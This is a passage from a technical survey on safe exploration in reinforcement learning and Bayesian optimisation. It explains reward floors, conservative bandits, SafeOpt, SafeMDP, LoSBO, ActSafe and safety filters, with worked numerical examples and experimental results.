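Suppose a sensor's errors are normally distributed, and an action's true value is one standard deviation above the floor. About 16% of readings will then fall below the floor even though the action is safe. Taken literally, a ban on *observing* a low value would forbid that action. The reverse error is more dangerous, because an action whose true value is one standard deviation below the floor will look safe about 16% of the time.

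*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) applies the floor to the true value of an action. Its method, SafeOpt, requires f(xₜ) ≥ h, where f(xₜ) is the true value of action xₜ and h is the floor. The agent sees only a noisy reading yₜ = f(xₜ) + nₜ, where nₜ is the noise, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Whether this is the right repair depends on where the noise comes from. In the rover problem that Turchetta and colleagues studied, the safety feature is a fixed property of each place, so any noise is measurement error and the agent can ignore it. But Sui and colleagues also consider medical treatment, and their f is an *expected* reward. If a pattern of spinal stimulation is painless on most days and agonising on a few, its average reward may still be well above the floor. The low readings on the bad days are accurate,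 and the patient needs a limit on the probability of such days.

### Who chooses the floor, and what it rules out

Someone has to choose the reward floor. In one of their experiments, Sui and colleagues recommended films and set the floor at the mean of all ratings, so a slightly below-average film counted as unsafe. That choice is harmless with films, but a badly chosen floor on a machine could be expensive. At a fuel level of 0.5, the turbine's floor of −1 permits humming up to about 7.2, while a floor of 0 would permit only 5.1. If the real chamber cracked at 6, an agent could never receive a reward below −1 and still destroy the turbine.

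Penalties have the same problem, because someone has to choose their size too. A floor is easier to check when it is set on a physical measurement than on a reward that mixes several quantities, because an engineer can compare it with the manufacturer's limits or the results of a test to destruction.

A floor can also exclude the best policy, in two ways. Sometimes the best policy itself produces rewards below the floor, for instance by running a machine hard enough to damage it, and the floor is meant to exclude it. In other cases the best policy is safe, but the agent can't establish this without trying unsafe options. For example, a drug might have two good dosage ranges with a harmful range between them. An agent that starts in one and moves outward in small steps, avoiding harmful doses, will never reach the other, even if it contains the best dose. Sui and colleagues concede that no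 safe algorithm can find the global optimum in general. They promise only that the agent will come close to the best option it can reach safely from its starting point.

The main remedy for this loss is more information at the start, such as a known safe dose in the second range. A designer who can tolerate a few violations can instead let the agent learn which actions are unsafe. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that an agent can do this in a finite expected number of steps.

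The fewer trials such an agent allows itself, the more likely it is to discard some safe actions. It can still receive rewards below the floor a finite number of times, so this option works only where the first few violations are tolerable.

### A floor on the running total

Businesses can often make up losses later. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind current revenue at any point. A bad hour is acceptable if the company has earned enough beforehand.

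They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. One action is the default, here the current website. The constraint is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀ for every round t

where μ(aₛ) is the expected reward of the action in round s, μ₀ is the expected reward of the default, and α is the fraction the company is willing to lose. For Zonlex, α = 0.1. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) describes α as a measure of the manager's willingness to take risks, with small values permitting only small losses.

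The left side minus the right side is the agent's surplus. Wu and colleagues call it a budget, but it is what the agent has saved, unlike the budget in a constrained Markov decision process, which limits total cost. Each round of the default adds αμ₀ to the surplus, and a round that earns nothing uses up (1 − α)μ₀. The agent therefore needs nine default rounds to offset one round that earns nothing when α = 0.1, and 99 when α = 0.01.

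Suppose the default earns 10 per step, α is 0.1, and a separate floor requires at least 5 at every step. Ten steps can then go as follows:

| Expected rewards | Total | Lowest surplus | Floor of 5 at every step | Floor on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine steps of 10, then 0 | 90 | 0 | Fails at step 10 | Passes |
| 0, then nine steps of 10 | 90 | −9 | Fails at step 1 | Fails at steps 1 to 9 |
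| Ten steps of 8 | 80 | −10 | Passes | Fails at every step |

The first two rows have the same total, but only the agent that saved first passes the test on the running total. The third agent never has a disastrous step, yet it fails that test because it is always 20% behind the default. Passing one test therefore does not guarantee passing the other.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, begins each round by finding the action that could plausibly have the highest reward. It then cautiously estimates what the surplus would be after that action. If the estimate is at least zero, the agent takes the action; otherwise it uses the default. The algorithm assumes that an untried action might earn nothing, so with α = 0.1 it can't try anything new before round 10, as in the first row.

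The constraint holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. Conservative UCB only adds a term that grows with 1/(αμ₀) to the worst-case loss from learning. A simpler method, which builds up enough surplus reward at the start to cover all later exploration, multiplies that loss by a factor that grows with 1/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case.

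This is a poor substitute for an absolute floor for two reasons. First, the model assumes that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits the loss in any single round, so it can't represent an accident that wipes out a year's revenue. Second, the main guarantee covers only expected rewards, so bad luck could still push Zonlex's actual income below the line, which is a problem for a manager worried about cash.

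### When exploring changes the situation

In full reinforcement learning, actions change the state, which makes it harder to build up a surplus of reward. Suppose an agent managing a warehouse orders far too much stock while exploring. Returning to the baseline ordering policy doesn't immediately restore the usual income, because the warehouse is still overfull. The surplus may therefore not grow for a while. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) identifies this delayed effect of actions as the main difference from bandits.

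They also explain why the constraint can't simply compare actual rewards. Even the best possible policy might have an unlucky run and fall behind the baseline, and an allowance for luck would have to grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Their constraint compares expected totals instead:

E[r₁ + … + rₜ | the policies the agent used] ≥ (1 − α) × E[r₁ + … + rₜ | the baseline from the start] for every t

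Their algorithm, CUCRL2, makes a pessimistic estimate of the constraint's left side before it adopts a new policy, and falls back on the baseline if that policy might break the constraint. They tested it on a simulated inventory problem in which the baseline earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 met the constraint at every value of α they tried, while the same algorithm without the constraint often broke it early in training. Conservative exploration is thus a form of training-time safety. As *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains, it constrains the learning algorithm, whereas a constrained Markov decision process constrains the policy the agent is trying to find.

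But CUCRL2's guarantee relies on a strong form of ergodicity, in which every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. A warehouse can satisfy this assumption because customers will eventually buy the extra stock, but a turbine can't if it can be wrecked beyond repair. The method's guarantee therefore protects a company's income only where permanent damage is impossible. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough for learning without restarts. They also give a version for fixed-length episodes, but each episode begins from the same state, so damage can't carry over.

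*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) uses a constraint that falls between the two kinds of floor. It requires the expected reward of *every* episode to stay close to the baseline's, so a surplus in one episode can't offset a shortfall in the next. If the first row of the table were two episodes of five steps, with the same 10% tolerance, each episode would have to earn 45. The first earns 50 but the second only 40, so the agent fails. Within an episode, good steps can still make up for a bad one. For example, rewards of 12, 12, 0, 12 and 12 add up to 48, which meets the constraint.

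## How can an agent stay above the floor in places it has not tried?

An agent that must never fall below the floor has to judge an action before taking it, using only evidence from other actions. Hans and colleagues' turbine agent relied on a fitted estimate, with no measure of how wrong it might be. Later methods put an error margin around every prediction, and the agent takes an action only if the lower end of that margin is above the floor.

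An agent can predict whether an untried action is safe only if similar actions have similar results. If safety could change abruptly between similar actions, even a thousand safe results would not show whether a neighboring action was safe. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without some assumption about smoothness. Much of the later dispute is about which assumption an engineer can check.

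### Predicting from nearby readings

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Here the function is f, which gives the true safety value f(x) of each action x. Before the agent has measured anything, the distribution covers all functions of a certain smoothness. Each reading makes the functions that pass far from it less likely. The updated distribution gives each action a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the tested actions and large far from them. The designer chooses in advance a formula called the *kernel*, which sets how closely the values of two actions are related at a given distance.

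The agent turns these numbers into a *confidence interval*, μ(x) plus or minus some multiple of σ(x). The lower end is l(x) and the upper end is u(x).

A second tool is the *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how steeply f can rise or fall. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two actions, their values can differ by at most L·d(x, x′). A lower bound at a tested action x therefore gives a lower bound at an untested action x′, and the agent can certify x′ as safe when

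l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where h is the floor.

Suppose a machine has one dial, and its safety value must not fall below 1.0. Before any reading, the agent estimates a safety value of 0 for every setting, with a standard deviation of 1. It then tests a setting it knows is safe and gets a reading of 2.22 from a sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. With the kernel exp(−d²/50) and L = 0.5, the predictions are as follows.

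| Distance from the tested setting | Best estimate | Interval of two standard deviations | Lower bound using L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.00 to 2.40 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.71 to 2.60 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 1.24 to 2.82 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.72 to 2.95 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.21 to 2.98 | 0.0 |

The lower bound at the tested setting is 2.0. Since 2.0 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, the rule certifies every setting up to a distance of 2. The setting at distance 3 is probably safe too, with a best estimate of 1.84, but the agent does not try it because the lower bound there is only 0.5.

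Designers can also use the third column to certify settings by checking whether the interval lies above the floor. In this example, that test certifies settings slightly further out, to just under 2.5. Sui and colleagues describe a more aggressive version of their method that accepts a setting if it passes either test, and they note that in practice designers can drop L and use the intervals alone.

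Both tests can fail if their assumptions are wrong. For example, if the designer assumes a slope of 0.5 but the true slope is 1, the setting at distance 2 could have a value of 0. The agent would certify that setting as safe, try it and fall below the floor.

### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, begins with a *seed set* that contains at least one action known to be safe. In each round the agent does the following:

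1. It updates the confidence intervals. For each action it keeps only the overlap of all the intervals so far, so the bounds can tighten but never loosen.
2. It applies the certification rule to find the current safe set.
3. It marks the *maximisers*, the safe actions that might be the best one. These are the actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
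4. It marks the *expanders*, the safe actions that might enlarge the safe set. An action qualifies if a value as high as its upper bound would certify at least one new action.
5. Among the maximisers and expanders, it tries the action with the widest interval.

On the dial, the agent has certified every setting within 2 of the tested one. The interval at setting 2 is 1.58 wide, against 0.40 at the tested setting. Its upper bound is 2.82, so setting 2 could be the maximum. It is also an expander, because if its true value were 2.82, the agent could certify settings up to 3.6 beyond it. The agent therefore tries setting 2 (or −2, which ties with it). If the reading is 1.7, the lower bound at setting 2 rises from 1.24 to about 1.53, and the agent can certify settings up to about 3.

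The expanders matter because an agent may have to try mediocre actions before it can certify a good one as safe. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, a simpler method that always tries the certified action with the highest upper bound. They ran both on 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because the actions at the edge of its safe set had low values, so it did not try them. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average.

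### What the theorem promises

SafeOpt makes two guarantees that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The true value of the chosen action is at or above the floor in every round, and after a finite number of rounds, the agent can identify an action whose value is within ε of the best it could have reached safely at that accuracy. The probability covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred should contain any violation.

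For this to hold, the intervals must contain the true function everywhere and in every round. Sui and colleagues use intervals of √βₜ standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

Here t is the round, and γₜ is the most information that t readings could provide about the function. B is an upper limit on the square of the function's *norm*, a number that grows as the function becomes rougher by the standards of the chosen kernel.

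The constants in this formula are so large that, for the dial with δ = 0.01, the first interval would extend at least 260 standard deviations each way. That is 2.2 ± 26 at the setting the agent has just tested, so the agent could not certify any neighbouring setting. The table above used two standard deviations, as many implementations do, but the theorem does not cover that choice.

### Films and spinal stimulation

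Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on two sets of recorded data. The first contained ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The algorithm could recommend only films that the person had rated, and it received the recorded rating as feedback. For one person, it started from *Return of the Jedi*, which that person had rated 5, the top score. It then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the floor. A similar algorithm without a safety rule fell below the floor on its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*.

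The second data set came from rats with spinal cord injuries. Researchers had stimulated the rats' spines 351 times through implanted electrodes, using 126 different electrode configurations, and measured the resulting muscle activity. Bad configurations hinder rehabilitation and are often painful, so the muscle response had to stay above a threshold. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable configurations, while the algorithm without a safety rule soon chose an unsafe one.

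These results are encouraging, although SafeOpt did make an unsafe film recommendation on rare occasions. The film test is the more realistic of the two because the algorithm learned what to expect from other people's ratings before it recommended films to a new person. In the spinal test, the researchers fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations themselves, so the algorithm began with a good estimate of how smooth the response was. A doctor with a new patient would have to get that estimate from another source.

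### From settings to places

SafeOpt can jump straight to any action it has certified, but a robot has to travel. SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, therefore adds their requirements that the agent can reach a state and get back safely. In round t, the agent may visit only the states in this set:

Ŝₜ = certified states ∩ states one step from Ŝₜ₋₁ ∩ states with a certified route back to Ŝₜ₋₁

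Within the set, the agent picks the expander it is most uncertain about, takes the shortest safe path there, makes a measurement and repeats. It ignores maximisers because it aims to map the safe region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold, even on the way to a measurement. After a finite number of measurements, it will also have found everything it can safely reach, up to the accuracy ε.

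The theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the agent knows them in advance. Turchetta and colleagues argue that the unknown safety measurement captures the uncertainty about the environment. That is reasonable for a rover that doesn't know how steep the ground is, but not for one whose wheels slip, because it can't be sure that following a planned route will get it home.

The test of SafeMDP used a real map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could move in four directions and would fail if it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees. To leave a margin, the test used a threshold of 25 degrees, which is a climb of about 47 centimetres per square. As in Moldovan and Abbeel's test, the rover could descend slopes it could not climb. The map had a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. Each version of the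 rover ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| Without the check for a way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the safety threshold | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
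| Without a preference for expanders | Made no unsafe move but explored only a small part of the area |

The second and third rows show that the rover needed both the threshold and the way back. But Turchetta and colleagues did not use the theorem's settings for the successful rover. They fixed β at 2 and certified moves directly from the intervals. They aimed for safety at each step rather than over the whole run, because every step into new territory uses up some of the permitted probability of failure. They also had to tune the kernel to make the rover both safe and able to explore. Tuning is easy in a simulation, but each failed attempt on Mars might mean losing a rover.

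SafeMDP can also waste effort, since it maps the whole safe region even if the rover only needs to reach one rock. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with GoOSE, an addition to a learning algorithm that has no safety rule of its own. The algorithm proposes an action, and the agent takes it if the action is already certified as safe. The agent explores only when a proposed action might be safe but it can't yet tell, and then it tries certified actions that would help it find out.

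### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The guarantee depends on B, which is difficult to know. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the mathematics of the norm and found no way to get a numerical limit on it from the kind of knowledge an engineer has. (Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a system using a probabilistic model such as a Gaussian process.) They also report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had replaced the theorem's intervals with a rule of thumb, usually a fixed two, three or four standard deviations. These implementations lose the theoretical guarantee.

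To measure how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 rounds per run. "Final performance" is how far the agent got from the floor toward the function's true maximum.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
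|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm limit of 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm limit of 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm limit of 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The second row is the most worrying. These runs used δ = 0.01, so the algorithm was supposed to have at most a 1% chance of crossing the floor on each function. The average violation rate was 0.86%, but on the worst function 1,338 of the 10,000 runs crossed the floor. An engineer with only one machine can't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst.

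The third and fourth rows show the price of caution. Even a correct limit left almost a third of the runs unable to start, and a limit twice as high as necessary stopped more than two thirds. These rows already use a much tighter formula than the original one. Its intervals extend

‖f‖ + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

standard deviations each way. Here ‖f‖ is the norm, for which the agent substitutes its limit. R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, I is the identity matrix, and K is the table of kernel values between the tested actions. For the dial after one reading, this comes to the norm limit plus 4.3. With a limit of 3, the lower bound at the tested setting is 1.47, and the agent can expand. With a limit of 10 it is 0.78, which is below the floor, so one reading isn't enough to certify any new setting.

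The norm can be estimated from data instead of guessed. *PACSBO* (2024) proposes a version of SafeOpt that doesn't need the norm in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, whereas earlier work had given statistical guarantees only for the estimate. But a function fitted to data tends to have a smaller norm than the true function, as the 2025 paper notes. A smooth curve through all the readings can't show a narrow dip between two of them, so a safety proof based on an estimated norm needs another assumption to rule out such dips.

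Fiedler and colleagues prefer to remove the norm from the safety rule altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies an untested action x′ after a reading y at x if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest error that the sensor can make. If the sensor on the dial is never wrong by more than 0.2, the reading of 2.22 certifies settings up to a distance of 2.04. The Gaussian process now only helps the agent choose which certified setting to try, so a poor model can waste trials but can't cause a violation. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty. In exchange, LoSBO has no theorem saying that it will eventually find the best reachable setting, although it outperformed the other versions in these tests.

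This is an improvement, because an engineer is more likely to know how sharply a machine responds to its dial than to know a norm, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that an agent can't safely learn L by experiment, since the experiments would already have to be safe. In their tests, they calculated L from the true function, which is unknown for a real machine, and added 10%.

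*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms that depend on a norm limit. This seems right for hard safety requirements, where even one violation is unacceptable. Where some violations are tolerable, designers can use the statistical method that Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) present in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, which widens or narrows the intervals according to how often they have been wrong. Its guarantee needs no assumption about the smoothness of the safety function, but it only limits the *rate* of violations to a level that the designer chooses. That level can't be zero because the agent has to make mistakes to learn from them, so the method would suit film recommendations much better than spinal stimulation.

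### The better region on the other side

Even with perfect assumptions, SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap. Sui and colleagues describe the limit with an operator that adds to a safe set S everything that the agent could certify after learning f within S to an accuracy of ε:

R(S) = S ∪ {x : some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h}

Repeating this step until it adds nothing new gives the largest region that the agent can ever certify at that accuracy. The rule certifies every action within a certain distance of x′, so it can't jump past an unsafe action to a safe one behind it in one step. As x′ gets closer to the unsafe action, f(x′) falls towards the floor and the distance shrinks to zero. On a machine with one dial, the agent has to stop there, but with two dials it may be able to go around the unsafe actions.

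*GoSafe* (2021), by Dominik Baumann and colleagues, proposes a way to cross the gap for agents that tune the controller of a moving system such as a robot. A bad controller usually takes some time to cause a failure, so the agent can try an uncertified controller from the far side of the gap, watch the robot's state, and switch to a trusted controller while that one can still recover. The agent learns from its earlier, certified trials which states are recoverable. If the new controller completes its run without a switch, the agent has a safe starting point in a new region. A 2023 successor, GoSafeOpt, extends the approach to systems with more dimensions.

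GoSafe can therefore find the best controller overall, but only if the agent can interrupt a trial. An agent can take over when a robot starts to wobble, but a dose of a drug can't be taken back, so GoSafe doesn't help the patient with two good dosage ranges. GoSafe also shares SafeOpt's weakness in practice. Fiedler and colleagues list it among the implementations that used a fixed interval, which for GoSafe was three standard deviations.

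### When the agent must also learn how the world works

SafeOpt and SafeMDP have to compare every candidate on a grid. With 50 values for each setting, two settings give 2,500 combinations and six give more than 15 billion. Fiedler and colleagues say such methods become impractical beyond about three settings, but a neural network policy can have hundreds of thousands. SafeMDP also requires a known transition model, which a learning robot often lacks.

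As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, approach both problems by having the agent learn a model of the *dynamics*, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Many models are consistent with the data at any time. The agent considers a policy safe only if its expected cost stays within the budget d under the worst of them:

max over plausible models of E[total cost of an episode] ≤ d

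Learning has two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task's reward and runs the safe policy that should take it through the states where its model is most uncertain. The data rule out some of the plausible models, so the worst case improves and more policies qualify as safe. In the second stage, the agent maximises reward under the same limit. Like SafeOpt's expanders, the first stage is meant to enlarge the safe set, which an agent that only followed reward might never do.

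The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including those during learning. It also guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can safely reach. It relies on the familiar assumptions of smooth dynamics with a known norm bound, a known cost function, and at least one policy that is safe from the start. A simulator or demonstrations could supply that policy.

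ActSafe guarantees safety during training, but its guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's because its budget, d, limits the average cost over possible episodes, while SafeOpt's floor applies to each action. If d is 0, the two guarantees are closer, because costs are never negative and an average of zero therefore rules out even one costly step.

The first tests used Gaussian processes on two simple simulations, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. ActSafe explored each for ten episodes and incurred no safety costs. A version that relied on its best model instead of guarding against the worst one did incur them, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety rule. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower reward than the others.

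In these tests, ActSafe enforced the limit with a large penalty on any predicted cost above the budget. This was a soft penalty, but the agent applied it to episodes simulated in its model, so it could reject a dangerous plan without first carrying it out. Whether this is safe depends on the model's predictions and on the penalty being large enough to outweigh any predicted gain.

The larger tests used a group of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The agent saw only camera images, and its policy had 750,000 parameters. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, ActSafe exceeded its budget much less than the rival methods. On three harder tasks, where the agent got little or no reward until it was close to success, ActSafe exceeded the budget only once, in GoToGoal. On a simulated humanoid that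 had to walk between poles, it had far fewer violations than OPAX but still had some.

In Safety Gym the budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so "one violation" means one breach of the budget, not one collision. Over five million steps, an agent could incur a total cost of about 120,000 after its warm-up without ever exceeding the budget. During the warm-up, which lasted 200,000 steps, the agent gathered data with no safety requirement, because a neural network with random initial weights can't usefully predict what is dangerous. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, and As and colleagues treated the agent's level of caution as a number to tune.

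The safety limit sometimes helped the agent learn. On a version of the cart and pole with rare rewards, ActSafe explored well enough in a million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX, which had no safety limit, spent part of its time in unsafe areas where there was nothing useful to find.

Taking 200,000 unprotected steps would be unacceptable for a robot in a real office. So As and colleagues also tried a warm-up in a simulator. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of GoToGoal, then moved to another with different motor gearing and floor damping. With its full safety method, the agent adapted safely. Without the caution about its model and the method that kept its plans within the limit, it did not always adapt safely. How much caution the agent needs depends on how closely the simulator matches the real environment, and too much caution can reduce the reward.

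## What happens when unsafe actions are blocked before they are executed?

SafeOpt and its relatives build safety into the rule by which the agent chooses what to try. Designers can also leave the learning algorithm alone and put a separate mechanism, a *safety filter*, between the agent and the machine. At every step:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter works out which states could follow and tests whether they all lie in the safe set.
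3. If they do, the machine executes the proposal. If not, the filter replaces it with an action that passes the test.

The test has to account for rewards beyond the next one. At a fuel level of 0.85 in Hans and colleagues' turbine simulation, raising the fuel earns a good reward but leads to an irrecoverable state. Keeping the fuel steady leads to a later reward of about −2.6 at best, below the floor of −1, so only reducing the fuel passes the test.

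A filter can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Masking* removes the unsafe actions beforehand, so the turbine agent would have "cut" as its only option. *Replacement* lets the agent propose any action and substitutes a trusted one, such as the backup policy's, if the proposal fails the test. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal. Suppose the turbine agent could change the fuel by any amount up to 0.05. From the same state, the smallest safe cut would be about 0.026, so projection would replace a proposed increase of 0.05 with that cut.

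With masking, the agent wastes no proposals, but the filter has to check every action, which is easy with three actions and difficult with a continuous range. Replacement needs only one trusted action per state, though that action may be far from the proposal. Projection changes the proposal as little as possible, but the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the result lies on the edge of the safe set. After a cut of 0.026, the turbine's reward later falls almost exactly to the floor.

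### Shields and barrier functions

Every filter needs a safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to compute one for systems with a limited number of states. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the humming never exceeds 7", and supplies a finite model of how the system can behave. An algorithm marks the states that break the rule, then keeps marking states from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding a marked one until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the safe set, and a filter called a *shield* blocks any action that could lead out of it.

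According to Kushwaha and Biron, shielded agents learned better than unshielded ones, but the method needs prior information about the system. A turbine also has infinitely many states, so the shield's designer would have to divide the possible levels of fuel and humming into boxes and reject a whole box if any state in it were unsafe. Large boxes would make the shield block many harmless actions, while using smaller boxes would increase the computing time.

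*Control barrier functions* avoid the boxes. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then accepts a control u only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under that control and α is a positive number. (The general form allows other increasing functions of h.) The system may approach the edge, but ever more slowly. For a robot driving towards a wall, h could be the distance to the wall. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 when it is half a metre away.

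If a control breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest control that satisfies the condition. Many machines move according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the machine does by itself and g describes how strongly the control u acts on it. The condition is then linear in u, and a computer can compute the replacement quickly enough to do so at every step.

The difficult part is finding a valid h. Distance works only if the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second each second, and it is 1.5 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it will crash, even though h is still 1.5. The condition requires its speed to drop to 1.5 or less immediately, which the brakes can't do, so the filter has no acceptable action to choose. A better h would subtract the braking distance from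 the distance to the wall, which would exclude states where the robot can no longer stop in time.

Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of infeasibility as an open problem for hard barrier filters, along with deadlock. In deadlock, a robot heading straight for a pillar that stands between it and its goal may stop and stay there, safe but unable to reach the goal.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

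A filter that blocks too much can reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of a filter that blocks every unsafe action and no others. In its setting, the agent must avoid a set of failure states at every step with probability 1. Ω* is the largest set of states from which some policy can guarantee this, and is the stochastic counterpart of the viability kernel. An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in Ω*.

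They define a *perfect* filter φ, which takes a state s and a proposed action a and returns the action to execute. It has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second property makes the filter "least restrictive", because it never interferes without need. During training, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent needs no information about it and simply observes what follows each proposal. Their theorem has three parts:

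1. The agent stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered environment.
3. A policy within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, executed through the same filter, is safe and within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The proof of the third part compares two Bellman equations. One takes the best value over all proposals after filtering, and the other takes the best value over safe actions only:

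max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

The two sides are equal because the filter can return every safe action and no others. Each equation has only one solution, so the best achievable values are the same.

Suppose action A is worth 5 in future reward, B is worth 3, and C is worth 9 but is unsafe. If the filter replaces C with B, proposing A, B or C is worth 5, 3 or 3, so A is the best proposal. If the filter replaced C with A instead, the highest value available would still be 5. But an overcautious filter that also blocked A would leave every proposal worth 3, and no amount of training could raise that to 5.

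The theorem assumes that:

- Ω* is not empty, and every training episode starts in it.
- The transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.
- The state and action spaces, the transitions, the rewards and the filter satisfy some technical conditions from measure theory.

The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that the algorithm's usual convergence conditions must also hold in the filtered environment. These include suitable step sizes and enough coverage of states and actions under the executed policy.

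The most demanding assumption is the perfect filter, because building one requires knowing Ω*, and therefore every possible outcome of each action. SafeOpt and SafeMDP need cautious trials to learn where it is safe to go, whereas a perfect filter has that information from the start. Oh and colleagues say that dynamic programming, the exact method of computing Ω*, doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. If every action carries even a tiny chance of failure, Ω* is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

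In the theorem, "no loss" means no loss relative to the best *safe* policy, so a filtered agent may still earn less reward than an unfiltered one. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it doesn't limit how long learning takes.

### Testing filters on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A small two-wheeled car had to stay inside a square wall. In the Goal task it drove to a fixed point while avoiding four pillars, and in the Circle task it drove as fast as possible around a circle. The car had 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to calculate Ω* exactly.

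They therefore trained a neural network to estimate the safety of each state and a fallback policy to keep the car safe, and built two filters from them. The *value-based* filter overrides the agent if the network's estimate is too low. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car stops without a violation. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so a successful simulation proves that the car can take the action and still stay safe.

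Both filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. The comparison methods were SAC without a filter, with episodes ending at any violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which trains under a cost limit. Each method was run five times, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

| Method | Violations in Goal | Violations in Circle | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
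| Rollout-based filter | None | None | Matched the value-based filter in Goal, highest in Circle |
| Value-based filter | Fewer than SAC or CPO | Fewer than SAC or CPO | At least as good as SAC |
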